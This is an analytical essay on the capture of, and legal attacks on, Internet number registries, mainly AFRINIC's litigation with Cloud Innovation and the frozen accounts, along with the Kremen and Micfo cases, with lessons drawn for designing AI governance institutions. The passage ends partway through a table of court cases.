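# Capture and legal attacks on Internet number registries: what they show for AI governance institutions

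## What an Internet number registry does and where its authority comes from

Five private non-profit bodies, called regional Internet registries, allocate Internet addresses, each in its own region of the world, and record who holds them. AFRINIC, the registry for Africa and the nearby islands of the Indian Ocean, is a company under Mauritian law. It has come close to collapse since 2020, with frozen bank accounts, dozens of lawsuits, the loss of its board, management by a court-appointed receiver, an annulled election and a petition to dissolve it. Its troubles are relevant to artificial intelligence because people who design international AI institutions often look to Internet governance for models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues that treats ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates Internet names and numbers worldwide,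 as a possible model for an International AI Organisation. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) compares the body that writes Internet protocols with a new foundation for the protocols that AI agents use. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) urge the United Nations to learn from Internet governance, though not to copy it. The question is which of AFRINIC's weaknesses an international AI body would share, and which safeguards worked.

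### Addresses, and what operators use the records for

An Internet Protocol (IP) address is a number that routers, the machines that pass data between networks, use to decide where to send each packet of data. The older kind, IPv4, is 32 binary digits long, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. People write an IPv4 address as four numbers between 0 and 255, as in 45.192.0.0. To write a block of consecutive addresses, they add a slash and the number of leading binary digits that all the addresses share. A smaller number after the slash means a larger block, so a /8 holds 16.8 million addresses and a /24 holds 256. The newer kind, IPv6, is 128 binary digits long, and its supply is inexhaustible for practical purposes. But much equipment still works only with IPv4 and can't communicate directly with equipment that uses only IPv6, so network operators still compete for IPv4 addresses, which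 are now bought and sold.

Each address has to be unique. If two unrelated networks used the same one, some of the traffic meant for the first would arrive at the second. *The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran and colleagues, 2013) treats keeping a register of allocations as a core requirement, so that no address goes to two parties at once. Two of the paper's four authors worked for registries, so it is an insiders' account. The registries also hand out autonomous system numbers, which identify whole networks to one another.

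The public part of the register is a database called WHOIS. An operator whose network is under attack can use it to look up who holds the attacking address and whom to contact. The registry also supports reverse lookup, which finds the domain name for an address, by directing queries about a block of addresses to the servers of the member that holds it. Many mail servers treat messages as suspicious if the sending address has no reverse lookup entry.

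Routing certificates guard against networks announcing addresses that belong to somebody else. Networks learn where to send traffic from each other's announcements, and the basic mechanism doesn't prevent false ones. So the registry certifies electronically that a member holds a block of addresses, and the member signs a statement naming the network that may announce it. Other operators can then set their routers to drop announcements that contradict the statement. The holder can authorise a different company to announce its addresses. For example, Hurricane Electric, a network operator that publishes routing data, lists a range of 1,024 addresses registered to Cloud Innovation, the Seychelles company led by Lu Heng that is AFRINIC's main opponent in court. A firm called cognetcloud INC announces the range under a valid signed authorisation.

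All these services depend on one database entry. According to AFRINIC's *IP Resources Management* (2026), when the registry reclaims a block, it removes the WHOIS entry along with the reverse lookup, routing records and certificates attached to it. A hosting company using that block would keep its machines and cables but lose its proof of a right to the addresses, and the larger networks that carry its traffic might well stop doing so.

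### One block, from the global pool to a customer

ICANN manages the global pool of addresses in its role as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). IANA gives large blocks to the registries, which issue smaller blocks to their members. Most members are Internet service providers, which assign addresses to their customers.

In May 2014, the stock of IPv4 addresses at LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and part of the Caribbean, fell below a /9, or 8.4 million addresses. This opened a reserve of recovered addresses, as Vegoda (2014) explained in *IANA IPv4 Recovered Address Space registry updated*. According to AFRINIC's summary of the rule, each of the five registries gets one-fifth of the reserve every six months. IANA's *Current Recovered IPv4 Pool* lists the range from 45.192.0.0 to 45.222.255.255, about two million addresses, as going to AFRINIC that same month.

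To get part of such a range, an organisation applies to AFRINIC, whose staff check the request against the published policies. If they approve it, they reserve a block of the right size and send an invoice that is valid for 45 days. Once the organisation pays, AFRINIC issues the block and records it in WHOIS.

On 1 December 2014 AFRINIC issued the first 1,048,576 addresses of the range to a holder in the Seychelles. The holder's identity comes from a mailing list for network operators, where Hubbard (2026) asked which ranges were associated with Cloud Innovation, in a post titled *Any cidr list for Cloud Innovation?* Another subscriber replied with four lines from AFRINIC's daily statistics file, all under one holder code. They total 6,291,456 addresses, which fits the usual figure of about 6.3 million for the company.

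IPinfo's *AS328608* lists 8,192 of these addresses, the block 45.192.128.0/19, under the name of Edgenext North America Corporation. Africa on Cloud, a South African hosting company, announces them. The listing identifies Edgenext as a user but doesn't show who provided the addresses or on what terms. After IANA sent the block to the African registry, it went to a Seychelles company and was then listed under the name of a North American one. The litigation later began over whether AFRINIC's rules permitted that sort of use.

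### A private company with members

The five registries have different legal forms. BTW Media's *The incorporation fallacy in internet governance* lists a Dutch association (RIPE NCC, for Europe and the Middle East), an Australian company and trust arrangement (APNIC, for the Asia-Pacific), a Virginia corporation without shares (ARIN, for North America and parts of the Caribbean), a Uruguayan civil association (LACNIC) and a Mauritian company (AFRINIC). Lu Heng finances BTW Media, and much of what has been published about the dispute comes from the parties to it, but nobody contests these facts. The by-laws of APNIC (1998), which its members amended as recently as February 2026, call its company a non-profit corporation.

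AFRINIC's (2020) bylaws make it a private company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders. Its members promise to contribute a fixed sum if it fails. For an AFRINIC director, that sum is 500 Mauritian rupees, or a little over ten US dollars. The company may not distribute income to its members. Its money comes mainly from fees, which the board sets after giving members and the wider community at least 60 days to comment.

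AFRINIC has three classes of member. Resource members hold addresses, and have shown a need for them, signed the service agreement and paid. Associate members have an interest in AFRINIC's work and may watch members' meetings but not vote. Registered members are the directors, and the bylaws define only this class as members within the meaning of the Mauritian Companies Act. This is odd because if AFRINIC lost all its directors, it would seem to lose its statutory members too.

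Directors and resource members vote together on the accounts, the auditor and changes to the bylaws, which need a 75 per cent majority. They also elect eight of the nine board members, six for the sub-regions of Africa and two chosen for their expertise. The chief executive holds the ninth seat automatically. The sitting board appoints the nomination committee, which settles the list of candidates, and the chief executive picks the staff who form the election committee. A later draft constitution from AFRINIC would bar serving directors from the nomination committee but still let the board appoint it.

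AFRINIC makes its rules about addresses through public policy meetings, held at least once a year. Anyone interested may attend and argue for a change in how the registry hands out addresses, whether or not they hold any. Participants discuss a proposal until they reach agreement, and the board ratifies the result. In urgent cases the board can adopt a policy by itself, but the policy lapses if the next public meeting does not endorse it. People call a registry a multistakeholder body because of this openness, which lets companies, engineers, civil society and governments make the rules together. The voters who elect directors, however, are largely the organisations whose use of addresses the registry has to check. Other registries have different membership rules. ARIN, for example, has trustee, general and service members, and an address holder that wants to be a general member must meet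 eligibility requirements beyond having a valid agreement.

### Contract, recognition and reliance

AFRINIC is the registry for Africa, but no treaty or statute gave it that role. Its power over a member starts with the service agreement, the contract under which the member receives addresses and accepts the registry's policies. Under the bylaws, the board may end a membership if it finds, "acting reasonably and in good faith", that the member no longer complies with those policies. Membership also ends when fees are three months overdue, unless the board decides otherwise. A member that leaves or loses its membership must return its addresses.

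But a contract binds both sides, and a member that rejects the board's finding can sue AFRINIC as it could any other supplier. As an ordinary company, AFRINIC lacks the immunity from national courts that many international organisations have under a treaty or an agreement with their host state. Its contracts also don't bind organisations that never signed one, and NRO's *RIR Governance Matrix* records that those that received addresses before the registries existed have no contract with AFRINIC. AFRINIC still lists these organisations in its database, but it can reclaim only addresses it issued itself.

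Recognition by ICANN gives a registry an exclusive role that contracts cannot. Anyone could found a company and publish a list of address holders, but IANA allocates addresses only to registries that ICANN recognises. *New IANA IPv4 allocation to AfriNIC (41/8)* (Barton, 2005) announced AFRINIC's first such block, of 16.8 million addresses, shortly after ICANN recognised the registry.

ICANN does not run the registries or write their regional rules. The registries act together through the Number Resource Organization (NRO), which they set up in 2003. A global address policy needs the agreement of every registry and of ICANN, according to the NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2* (2025), a draft of new rules for the system. Each region in turn sends three people to a council that advises ICANN's board on addresses and appoints two of the board's members. The region's community elects two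 of the three, and its registry appoints the other.

The register has practical effect because network operators habitually rely on it. Housley and colleagues treat whether and how anyone announces an address as outside the registry system. An operator could keep carrying traffic for a block that AFRINIC had reclaimed, and AFRINIC would have no technical means of stopping it. AFRINIC's account of how it cleans reclaimed blocks supports this. Its staff have to ask the keepers of other routing databases to delete stale entries, batch by batch, and they can do nothing about private blacklists. For three years AFRINIC has not reissued any reclaimed addresses, because some were still on such lists.

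In practice, operators' reliance on the registry is probably the strongest of the three supports for its authority. A court in one country can freeze a registry's money or suspend its board, but it cannot easily make operators everywhere trust a different list. But nobody is obliged to trust the registry, and it could lose that trust without any court action if its database went stale during a long crisis.

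### The recognition criteria of 2001

ICANN's *Criteria for Establishment of New Regional Internet Registries* (2001), usually known as ICP-2, sets the conditions for recognizing a new regional registry. APNIC, ARIN and RIPE NCC, the only regional registries at the time, helped to draft it, and ICANN's board accepted it on 4 June 2001. By then, plans had been announced for registries in Latin America and Africa. An applicant must meet all ten of its criteria.

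A registry must serve a region of roughly continental size, and each region should have only one, because rival registries would fragment the address space and confuse the people who depend on it. An applicant must show that "a very substantial majority" of the region's Internet service providers support it and will help pay for it. Its policy process must be open and transparent, with at least one public meeting a year. It must treat everyone who receives its services equally, and it should be an independent, not-for-profit association with open membership.

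The remaining criteria are more operational. A registry must be technically competent, follow global policies on conserving addresses, publish a plan of activities, have a budget that the community supports, keep proper records with the core documents in English, and keep what members disclose confidential. Government grants are acceptable at the start, though ICANN expected members to fund the registry eventually.

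These are tests for an applicant. Some, such as record-keeping, read as lasting duties, but ICP-2 gives nobody the job of checking whether a registry still meets them ten or twenty years later. It mentions audits only to require that the relevant information be available in English. *RIR Governance Document* (Potter, Lescano and Blumberg, 2026), a presentation on the planned successor to ICP-2, names two gaps: a registry's continuing responsibilities, and derecognition, the withdrawal of its authority to serve its region. A third gap is that ICP-2 requires a single registry per region but has no provision for anyone to step in if that registry stops working. An applicant also has to prove broad support only once, at its founding, which does little to protect against a later change in who controls the registry.

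### The legal terms

A body is captured when its decisions come under the control of an interest it exists to constrain or to serve impartially. A registry could be captured through elections, if members with a commercial stake in looser rules won enough board seats. Litigation can have a similar effect without an election, when defending a decision becomes so expensive that the registry stops making such decisions.

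An injunction is a court order to do something or to refrain from it, often for as long as a case lasts. It could forbid a registry from cancelling a membership until the court has ruled on whether the cancellation was lawful. An attachment order, or garnishee order, freezes money that a third party such as a bank holds for a defendant. It takes effect before the court has decided the claim and may leave the defendant unable to pay its staff.

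A quorum is the minimum number of directors or members who must be present for a decision to be valid. For AFRINIC's annual members' meeting, the quorum is five directors, four of them from regional seats, and five members. This meeting elects the directors, so if too few remain, vacant seats cannot be filled in the ordinary way.

In receivership, a court appoints a receiver to manage the organisation, with the powers granted in the court's order. The organisation continues to exist and may recover. In a winding-up, the court orders the organisation dissolved, and a liquidator sells its assets, pays its creditors and distributes the remainder as the law and the bylaws direct. AFRINIC's members can also choose liquidation by a 75 per cent vote. Liquidation is routine for most companies, but a registry's most important possession is a list on which other people's networks depend, and ICP-2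 does not name anyone to take it over.

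## Addresses acquire a price, 2001 to 2019

When ICANN accepted ICP-2 in 2001, an address cost nothing beyond the registry's fees. An applicant showed how many machines it had to connect, and the registry issued enough addresses for them. The engineers who set Internet standards had already concluded, in about 1992, that four billion addresses would be too few, and they designed IPv6 in response (Huston, 2026, *IP Addresses Through 2025*). Geoff Huston, now chief scientist at APNIC, argued in a December 1994 paper that inefficient use of the address pool was a larger problem than its exhaustion. *The Formation of IPv4 Address Markets* (Huston, 2021) quotes that paper.

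Engineers expected IPv6 to take over before IPv4 addresses ran out, but operators stretched the IPv4 supply with network address translation, which lets a router share one public address among many customers. By Huston's count, more than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion announced addresses. Sharing addresses worked well enough that few operators hurried to switch to IPv6, so most still wanted IPv4 addresses when the registries had almost none left.

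### From rationing to trade

IANA handed out the last of its large blocks in early 2011. APNIC reached its final /8 later that year, and RIPE NCC followed in 2012. LACNIC ran low in 2014, and ARIN's free pool reached zero on 24 September 2015. AFRINIC was the last to reach its final /8, in April 2017, and it did not begin limiting successful applicants to blocks of about a thousand addresses until January 2020.

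An operator that needed more than the ration had to get addresses from an existing holder, and the registries changed their rules to permit this. The literature review in *AfriNIC*, a student research report (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the registries had little choice, because holders would have sold addresses anyway and unrecorded sales would have made the register inaccurate. The registries also hoped that holders would give up unused addresses if they could sell them.

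Huston finds mixed evidence for that hope. The transfer logs since 2012 cover 342 million addresses, about 9 per cent of all those issued, though some blocks changed hands more than once. But the biggest falls in the number of idle addresses came when the US Department of Defense and Amazon started announcing blocks they already held.

Leasing is harder to observe because the WHOIS record doesn't have to change and the parties can keep the terms confidential. The registered holder collects rent while the customer's network announces the addresses under the holder's signed authorisation. Huston compared routing data with the transfer logs and found that only about 7 per cent of the address blocks that moved to a different network in 2025 matched a recorded transfer. Most of the other moves probably had ordinary technical causes, so the unmatched share is only an upper limit on unrecorded deals.

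Before 2016 an address sold for just under $10. The price doubled by the start of 2019, held at $20 to $25 until mid-2020, and then climbed to between $45 and $60 by the end of 2021. It has since fallen by more than half. Huston attributes the fall to the large cloud companies, above all Amazon, which had bought what they needed and left the market. IPv4Center, a vendor, gives a mean of $20.30 in its *IPv4 Market Report August 2026* (2026). Large blocks sell for less, averaging just under $10 per address in February 2026, according to broker data in CircleID's *IPv4 Market Enters 2026 with Softer Prices but Durable Demand* (2026). Even so, lenders accept addresses as collateral for corporate loans, according to *IPv4 address block prices continue to fall* by SIDN, the Dutch domain-name registry.

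### The attraction of the last free pool

For about a year and a half after September 2015, AFRINIC was the only registry still issuing IPv4 addresses under something like the old rules. A company that wanted 32,768 addresses could buy them for roughly $300,000 or, if it could show a need in Africa, apply to AFRINIC. The current schedule in AFRINIC's *Membership Fee and Payment Facilities* lists an annual fee of $6,400 for a holding of that size, so the purchase price would cover nearly fifty years of fees.

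Only the test of need separated the two prices, and AFRINIC's staff applied it by reading what applicants sent them. Anyone who passed, honestly or not, received addresses worth far more than they cost. The temptation existed outside Africa too, and Huston finds that between 2019 and 2021 a visible group of holders around the world appeared to obtain new addresses, keep them for the minimum period of about two years, and then sell them.

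Seychelles has 7.5 million addresses, or 68.5 per resident, the most of any country. The United States has 4.7 per resident, and the world average is 0.45. Huston cautions that these figures are based on the holder's corporate seat, which may be far from where anyone uses the addresses. Cloud Innovation holds about 84 per cent of the Seychelles total.

### What a large holding is worth in court

Cloud Innovation's 6,291,456 addresses illustrate how scarcity changed the balance between a registry and its members. The table values them at the prices above and compares the result with the $6.61 million that AFRINIC's *2026 Approved Budget* allocates for a year's operations.

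| Period | Price per address | Value of the holding | Multiple of AFRINIC's 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | about $10 | $63 million | 10 |
| 2019 to mid-2020 | $20–25 | $126–157 million | 19–24 |
| End of 2021 | $45–60 | $283–377 million | 43–57 |
| February 2026, large blocks | about $10 | $63 million | 10 |
| August 2026, mean of all sizes | $20.30 | $128 million | 19 |

The holding's true value is uncertain, because nobody could sell six million addresses at once without lowering the price, and a buyer would pay less for a block under dispute. The large-block price of $10 an address is therefore the more cautious choice. Even at that price, the holding is worth about ten times the registry's annual budget.

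The fee is tiny by comparison. AFRINIC's largest members pay $38,400 a year, according to BTW Media's *AfriNIC's Membership Fee Carries Registry Continuity Risk*, which takes the figure from AFRINIC's schedule. For a holding of this size, that is about 0.6 cents per address. A member with the minimum of 256 addresses pays $1,000, or $3.91 per address, 640 times as much. The gap arises because AFRINIC charges by size category. As AFRINIC (2018) explained in a fee proposal, members in the same category pay the same fee even when their holdings differ.

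Suppose a lawsuit raises the holder's chance of keeping addresses worth *V* by *d*. The holder gains on average if the suit costs less than *d* × *V*. With *V* at $63 million, an improvement of ten percentage points justifies spending up to $6.3 million, nearly as much as AFRINIC spends in a year. At the August 2026 mean price, the same improvement justifies up to $12.8 million. Delay is also valuable, because a holder that leases its addresses collects rent for every month that an injunction keeps them in the register, so even a suit that it eventually loses may pay for itself.

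The registry, by contrast, can't sell the addresses it reclaims, and it loses the member's fee. In theory it could reissue them in blocks of 1,024, each to a new member paying $1,400 a year, and collect $8.6 million annually. But that would take 6,144 new members, and AFRINIC has about 2,400 now. The stronger reason to fight is that other members will notice if it gives in.

AFRINIC also has limited money. According to its accounts, it took in $6.3 million in 2025 and spent $5.1 million, including some legal fees. It could have paid lawyers about $1.2 million more that year before drawing on savings. It held about $21 million in cash at the end of March 2026, but most of the year's fees fall due before then and have to last until December. A long case could use up its emergency reserve, and a court order freezing its accounts would cut off all of its money at once.

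Given this arithmetic, a registry can't count on the cost of litigation to deter a large holder, but the holder can reasonably hope that it will deter the registry. The arithmetic doesn't show who is in the right, because a member that had followed every rule would have just as much reason to spend millions defending its addresses.

### Kremen v. ARIN

The first notable court challenge to a registry's control of addresses came before addresses were scarce. In April 2001, Gary Kremen won a $65 million judgment against Stephen Cohen in a long fight over the domain name sex.com. Cohen also held blocks of addresses, and that September the court ordered ARIN to transfer them to Kremen. ARIN refused to do so on the order's terms. *Kremen Loses Challenge to ARIN's IP Address Allocation Policies* (Goldman, 2007) reports that ARIN was willing to make the transfer, but only on conditions that Kremen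 would not accept.

Kremen sued ARIN in federal court in California in April 2006. Five of the eight claims alleged violations of federal and state competition law, including monopoly. The other three were conversion (wrongfully keeping another person's property), breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. If Kremen had won on conversion, the court would have treated addresses as something a person can own, and ARIN's policies would have mattered much less.

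In *Kremen v. American Registry For Internet Numbers Ltd* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all eight claims because Kremen had sued too late. The time limit was three years for conversion and four for the other claims, and both periods began in November 2001, when ARIN first refused his request. Kremen argued that each later refusal caused new harm, but Judge James Ware held that ARIN had only repeated its original decision. The judge also noted that non-profit status doesn't exempt an organisation from competition law.

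ARIN's supporters preferred a separate order from the same judge. In *that court case*, a thread on one of ARIN's mailing lists, a participant quoted the order's statement that ARIN allocates addresses under a service agreement "which obligates registrants to comply" with ARIN's guidelines. Another participant replied that the real legal questions remained unanswered and that ARIN "just got lucky". Curran (2006), who sat on ARIN's board, answered that the judge had changed the earlier order without needing to. The separate order supported ARIN's view that addresses come with a contract, but no court had tested that view against Kremen's competition and property claims.

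### The Micfo fraud

By 2014, addresses were valuable enough to steal. Amir Golestan ran Micfo, a company in South Carolina. According to the US Justice Department's summary of the indictment, in CircleID's *735K Fraudulently Obtained IP Addresses Have Been Revoked* (2019), he and Micfo invented "Channel Partners" from February 2014. These were companies with fictitious officers and deceptive websites, which they used to apply for addresses. They obtained about 757,760. Prosecutors valued these at $9.9 million to $14.4 million, which works out at $13 to $19 each.

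The scheme failed in 2018 when ARIN's staff examined transfer requests from Micfo and one of the invented companies. *ARIN Taking a Hard Line on Fraud Pays Off* (ARIN, 2021) describes the dispute that followed ARIN's request for documents. Just before Christmas 2018, Golestan's companies asked a federal court in Virginia for an emergency order to stop the registry, and the judge immediately ruled for ARIN. The companies also began an arbitration under ARIN's service agreement, the first time anyone had used that clause in two decades. When the arbitrator ordered Golestan to answer questions under oath, he invoked his constitutional right not to testify.

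The arbitration ended on 1 May 2019. ARIN calls the result an award that let it revoke the addresses and required Golestan's side to pay $350,000 towards its legal costs. KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech CEO Pleads to Wire Fraud in IP Address Scheme* (2021) describes a settlement in which Micfo returned most of the addresses it hadn't already sold. ARIN later referred to a "civil settlement", so the two sides may have agreed the terms and had the arbitrator adopt them. ARIN recovered about 532,000 addresses that month, but did not take back those that had gone to honest buyers outside its region.

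In the criminal case, Golestan and Micfo pleaded guilty to all twenty counts of wire fraud on the second day of trial in November 2021. In September 2023, the judge sentenced Golestan to five years in prison. The sentence also included $76,978 in restitution to ARIN and the forfeiture of some of the addresses, according to ARIN's *Micfo's Amir Golestan Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal Prison* (2023).

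Forged affidavits decided the dispute. ARIN required notarised documents for allocations and transfers, and Golestan had supplied affidavits from people who didn't exist, which gave each tribunal simple proof of fraud. It is harder to draw conclusions from the Micfo case about a member that applied under its own name and later used its addresses in a way the registry disliked. ARIN's lawyers, who wrote its account of the case, believe that Golestan sued mainly to make enforcement too expensive. If so, the tactic failed quickly, since a judge refused the first order he sought and ARIN got some of its money back.

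### Trouble inside AFRINIC

ARIN's staff had caught an outsider, but AFRINIC's worst losses began inside its own office, when its leadership was already in difficulty. In March 2018 the head of external relations alleged that the board's chair and vice-chair and the head of finance had planned to get her dismissed. She also alleged that the chair had sexually harassed a member of staff. An independent committee found evidence of one incident of harassment but not of bullying or intimidation, and concluded that the chair had breached a non-disclosure agreement. The chair and vice-chair resigned.

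Some members criticised both the findings and the board's handling of the complaints. In the board election that May, most voters chose "none of the above". That was about the strongest protest open to them, but it was limited because the sitting board still appointed the committee that would choose the next candidates.

The altered records came to light the following year. Ronald Guilmette, an independent researcher, had warned AFRINIC of suspicious activity in 2016 and 2017. In March 2019 AFRINIC received an order from the Supreme Court of Mauritius, requested by the US Federal Bureau of Investigation, about several suspicious blocks. The board commissioned an investigation in July with APNIC's help. In September the South African news site MyBroadband published an investigation with Guilmette, and in December they accused a senior AFRINIC employee of stealing 4.1 million addresses. MyBroadband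 first valued the addresses at $54 million and later at $80 million.

AFRINIC dismissed the employee after APNIC reported its findings that December. According to AFRINIC's *WHOIS Database Accuracy Report* (2021), its disciplinary process found that the employee had abused hostmaster access, which is used to manage entries in the register, and had moved addresses from AFRINIC's pool to a private company he owned, which sold them. These are an employer's findings, not a court's, and the police inquiry was still open when AFRINIC published the report in January 2021.

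The audit divided the addresses into two groups. About 2.37 million came from AFRINIC's own pool and had gone to organisations with no right to them. Some of these were falsely labelled as legacy addresses, which organisations received before the registries existed. The label helped hide this, because legacy holders have no contract with AFRINIC and pay it no fees, so a missing agreement or invoice would look normal. A block of 65,536 addresses, the most common size on AFRINIC's list, was worth about $600,000 even at 2015 prices.

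The other 1.8 million were genuine legacy addresses whose records somebody had compromised. The blocks were mostly dormant, and some of the holders no longer existed or had changed their names. One block belonged to South Africa's Atomic Energy Board and another to a provincial education department. Between 2012 and 2015, some contact entries were given new email addresses at domains that matched the holder's name. AFRINIC found that these domains were much newer than the address holdings. Sellers sometimes passed the email domain to the buyer along with the addresses, which left AFRINIC with almost no way to reach the original holder.

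AFRINIC also checked its records for 2,824 blocks issued between 2005 and 2019. Only nine lacked a record of a request, and all nine had gone to one company, Fiber Grid, in 2012 and 2013. This suggests that the ordinary application process was properly documented and that most of the losses occurred outside it. But AFRINIC was checking its own work, and a recorded request could still be false, as ARIN had learned from Micfo. The audit was also separate from AFRINIC's later complaint against Cloud Innovation, which concerned the use of addresses that AFRINIC had issued itself.

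AFRINIC recovered the addresses slowly. By December 2020 it had taken back 1.06 million of those missing from its pool and was still reviewing the other 1.31 million, held by Fiber Grid and a company called LogicWeb. It had also reversed the changes to about 468,000 legacy addresses and moved 394,000 to the original holders' parent companies after checking the paperwork. Another 937,000 legacy addresses stayed locked because AFRINIC could not yet tell who their rightful holders were.

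AFRINIC also tightened its controls. A senior staff member now reviews each request before an invoice goes out, and daily reports compare the internal registry with the public database to catch changes made in only one of them. An outside firm hosts a whistleblower channel. These measures make it harder for one employee to alter the register unnoticed, but they don't stop a holder from going to court to keep addresses AFRINIC wants back. Two companies, Afri Holdings and Netstyle A., and a businessman, Elad Cohen, had already asked the Supreme Court of Mauritius to make the registry restore reclaimed addresses and stop reclaiming more. LogicWeb also began legal action in early 2021, after AFRINIC took back LogicWeb's block.

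## AFRINIC tries to reclaim addresses and its accounts are frozen, 2020 to 2022

AFRINIC was still tracing the addresses missing from its own pool when it challenged Cloud Innovation over the 6,291,456 addresses it had issued to the company in the ordinary way between 2013 and 2016. In June 2020 AFRINIC wrote to the company about what it regarded as breaches of the service agreement and asked for an explanation. According to News Sentinel's *Litigation between the African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) and Cloud Innovation*, which gives AFRINIC's side, the company had not corrected these by March 2021, so AFRINIC began the agreement's procedure for members in breach. Its letter of 10 March gave Cloud Innovation 30 days to answer. The company went to court after two weeks.

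### The argument over the contract

AFRINIC's case starts from how Cloud Innovation obtained the addresses. The company described a need in the African region, AFRINIC approved the request, and the company signed the service agreement. CircleID's *Africa Is Not a Digital Quarry*, an opinion piece hostile to Lu Heng, says that a holder who signs agrees to use the addresses "according to justified need", within the registry's policies and in a way consistent with accurate records. On this reading, an address is closer to a licence than to property, and the board may end the membership of a holder that puts it to a different use, because that holder no longer has a reason to keep it.

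Cloud Innovation says it broke no rule by leasing addresses to customers outside Africa. In a 2021 press release, *Litigations and Supreme Court Orders concerning AFRINIC*, the company maintained that it had "consistently abided by relevant laws and policies". Lu goes further in *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC*, arguing that registries should keep accurate records without controlling who owns addresses, where they go or what holders earn from them. But that argument is about what registries ought to do, and it wouldn't help a company that had promised something else. The company's better, narrower legal point is that AFRINIC can enforce only the terms Cloud Innovation accepted, so AFRINIC has to identify a term that forbids this kind of leasing and prove that the company broke it.

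No court has yet decided whether Cloud Innovation broke the contract. The answer depends largely on how long the company's original statement of need binds it. If the statement must remain true while the company holds the addresses, a large leasing business abroad is hard to reconcile with it. If AFRINIC may test need only when it issues addresses, the company was free to find other customers later. A judge would also have to establish what the company told AFRINIC between 2013 and 2016.

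The company's second argument didn't depend on how anyone read the contract. If AFRINIC took the addresses back before a trial and then lost, it couldn't easily undo the harm, because the customers using them would have gone elsewhere. AFRINIC would lose much less by waiting. Courts issue interim injunctions for this reason. AFRINIC's lawyers replied that the agreement already let the company defend itself by answering the letter.

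### The membership ends and resumes

On 29 March 2021 a judge in chambers, who decides urgent applications without a full trial, barred AFRINIC from terminating or suspending Cloud Innovation's membership while she considered the company's request. That protection ended on 7 July, when she set the application aside in the Supreme Court of Mauritius judgment *Cloud Innovation Ltd v African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) Ltd* (2021). She did so on a formality, because Cloud Innovation had not appointed an agent or attorney to give evidence for it in the way that Mauritian law on powers of attorney requires.

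The next day, AFRINIC's board ended Cloud Innovation's membership with immediate effect but allowed a 90-day grace period before reclaiming the addresses. Cloud Innovation heard of the decision just after midnight on 9 July. Its first request for a new injunction failed on 11 July, partly because it had not told the judge whether it had answered AFRINIC's March letter. It tried again on 13 July, and the judge ordered AFRINIC not to act on the board's resolution, freeze or reclaim any addresses, or deny the company access to the WHOIS database.

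AFRINIC did not immediately comply with the order. When the parties returned to court on 15 July, its lawyer said he had been unaware of this and promised that AFRINIC would obey the order in full. The judge then discharged the order because AFRINIC had now promised the court to do what it required. Sysadmin Journal's *Cloud Innovation Ltd loses appeal against AFRINIC* reports that AFRINIC's chief executive, Eddy Kayihura, told the community the same day that his team was reversing the termination. Cloud Innovation claims that AFRINIC restored the membership only late that night, after a warning about contempt of court.

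### How the attachment order worked

Cloud Innovation had already petitioned in May for US$1.8 billion in compensation and for entry in AFRINIC's statutory register of members, which the bylaws reserve for directors. On 23 July, without hearing AFRINIC, a judge gave Cloud Innovation provisional authority to attach up to $50 million in AFRINIC's accounts at SBM Bank and Mauritius Commercial Bank.

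An attachment bars the bank from paying out its customer's money. Judges hear only the claimant at first, because a debtor with advance notice could move the money. The claimant must next ask the court to validate the attachment, as Cloud Innovation did on 27 July, and the defendant can then oppose it. The defendant can also ask the court to lift the attachment or limit it to a smaller sum.

The claimant acts at its own risk. The court's permission does not protect it from liability, and if the measure proves unjustified, it may have to pay for the damage caused. Cloud Innovation used the full expression, "at its own risks and perils", that September, when it asked to seize the 6.9 million unused addresses in AFRINIC's pool, a request that a judge refused four days later. This risk ought to discourage weak claims, but the defendant must first survive the freeze and then win a further case.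 AFRINIC's *Court Cases*, a public list that runs to June 2026, includes a dispute over the legal costs of this episode but no separate suit by AFRINIC for its losses. A court can also make a claimant put up money in advance as security. AFRINIC asked for this in a later injunction case, and an appeal on the subject was still open in 2026.

The order's ceiling was far above AFRINIC's cash, which came to $9.2 million at the end of 2020 and $11.9 million at the end of 2021, according to the annual report cited in BTW Media's *Freezing a Registry's Bank Accounts*. In May 2021 the board had put another $2 million into a strategic reserve and required three signatures for any withdrawal. This rule protected against a dishonest manager but could not stop a court from freezing the money.

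AFRINIC's board chair, Subramanian Moonesamy, told members by email that one bank had frozen AFRINIC's accounts, according to Sookun's *The bank account of the African Regional Internet Registry, AFRINIC, has been frozen*. AFRINIC later reported that all its accounts were frozen and that it couldn't meet its financial commitments. It asked the court on 26 July to vary the freezing order, and the court refused on 13 August. That month the board authorised Kayihura to take on up to $600,000 of debt. Supporters donated $504,000. The court eventually let AFRINIC use part of its money for running costs, according to Sookun's *AFRINIC regains access to its banks accounts*.

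AFRINIC still finished the year with a surplus of $1.9 million. BTW Media concludes that AFRINIC had enough money but had failed to keep its operating funds separate from the funds exposed to lawsuits. BTW Media is Lu's outlet, and Lu's company obtained the order, so it has an obvious interest in blaming AFRINIC. But the figures come from AFRINIC's own accounts, and they show that healthy finances did not protect it.

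On 15 October, after the freeze had lasted twelve weeks, the judge declared the provisional order null and void and rejected the request to validate it. Cloud Innovation had not authorised its attorney to begin attachment proceedings. This was the second case the company had lost because of defective paperwork. Again the court did not reach the substance, so no judge ruled on whether the claim justified freezing $50 million or whether a registry's accounts deserve special treatment. Kayihura announced the result that afternoon in a message that Tinka forwarded to other network operators (Tinka 2021, *Update on legal case*).

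The company applied the same month for a smaller attachment of $10 million, which would have let AFRINIC withdraw $100,000 a month for vital expenses. Judging by its 2021 accounts, AFRINIC spent more than $4 million a year, so the allowance would have covered less than a third of its costs. A judge refused the request on 18 October. Cloud Innovation appealed against both decisions and later withdrew the appeals.

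### Fifty-three entries on a list

AFRINIC's list has 53 entries from June 2020 to December 2022. Cloud Innovation brought 29 of them, other companies 16, individuals four, and AFRINIC three. The City of Cape Town brought the remaining one, an application to intervene in someone else's case. The table sorts Cloud Innovation's entries by type and by their status on the list.

| Type of case | Filed | Produced an interim order | Set aside, voided or withdrawn | Still listed as pending |
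|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | 11 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Stay, to suspend a judgment | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
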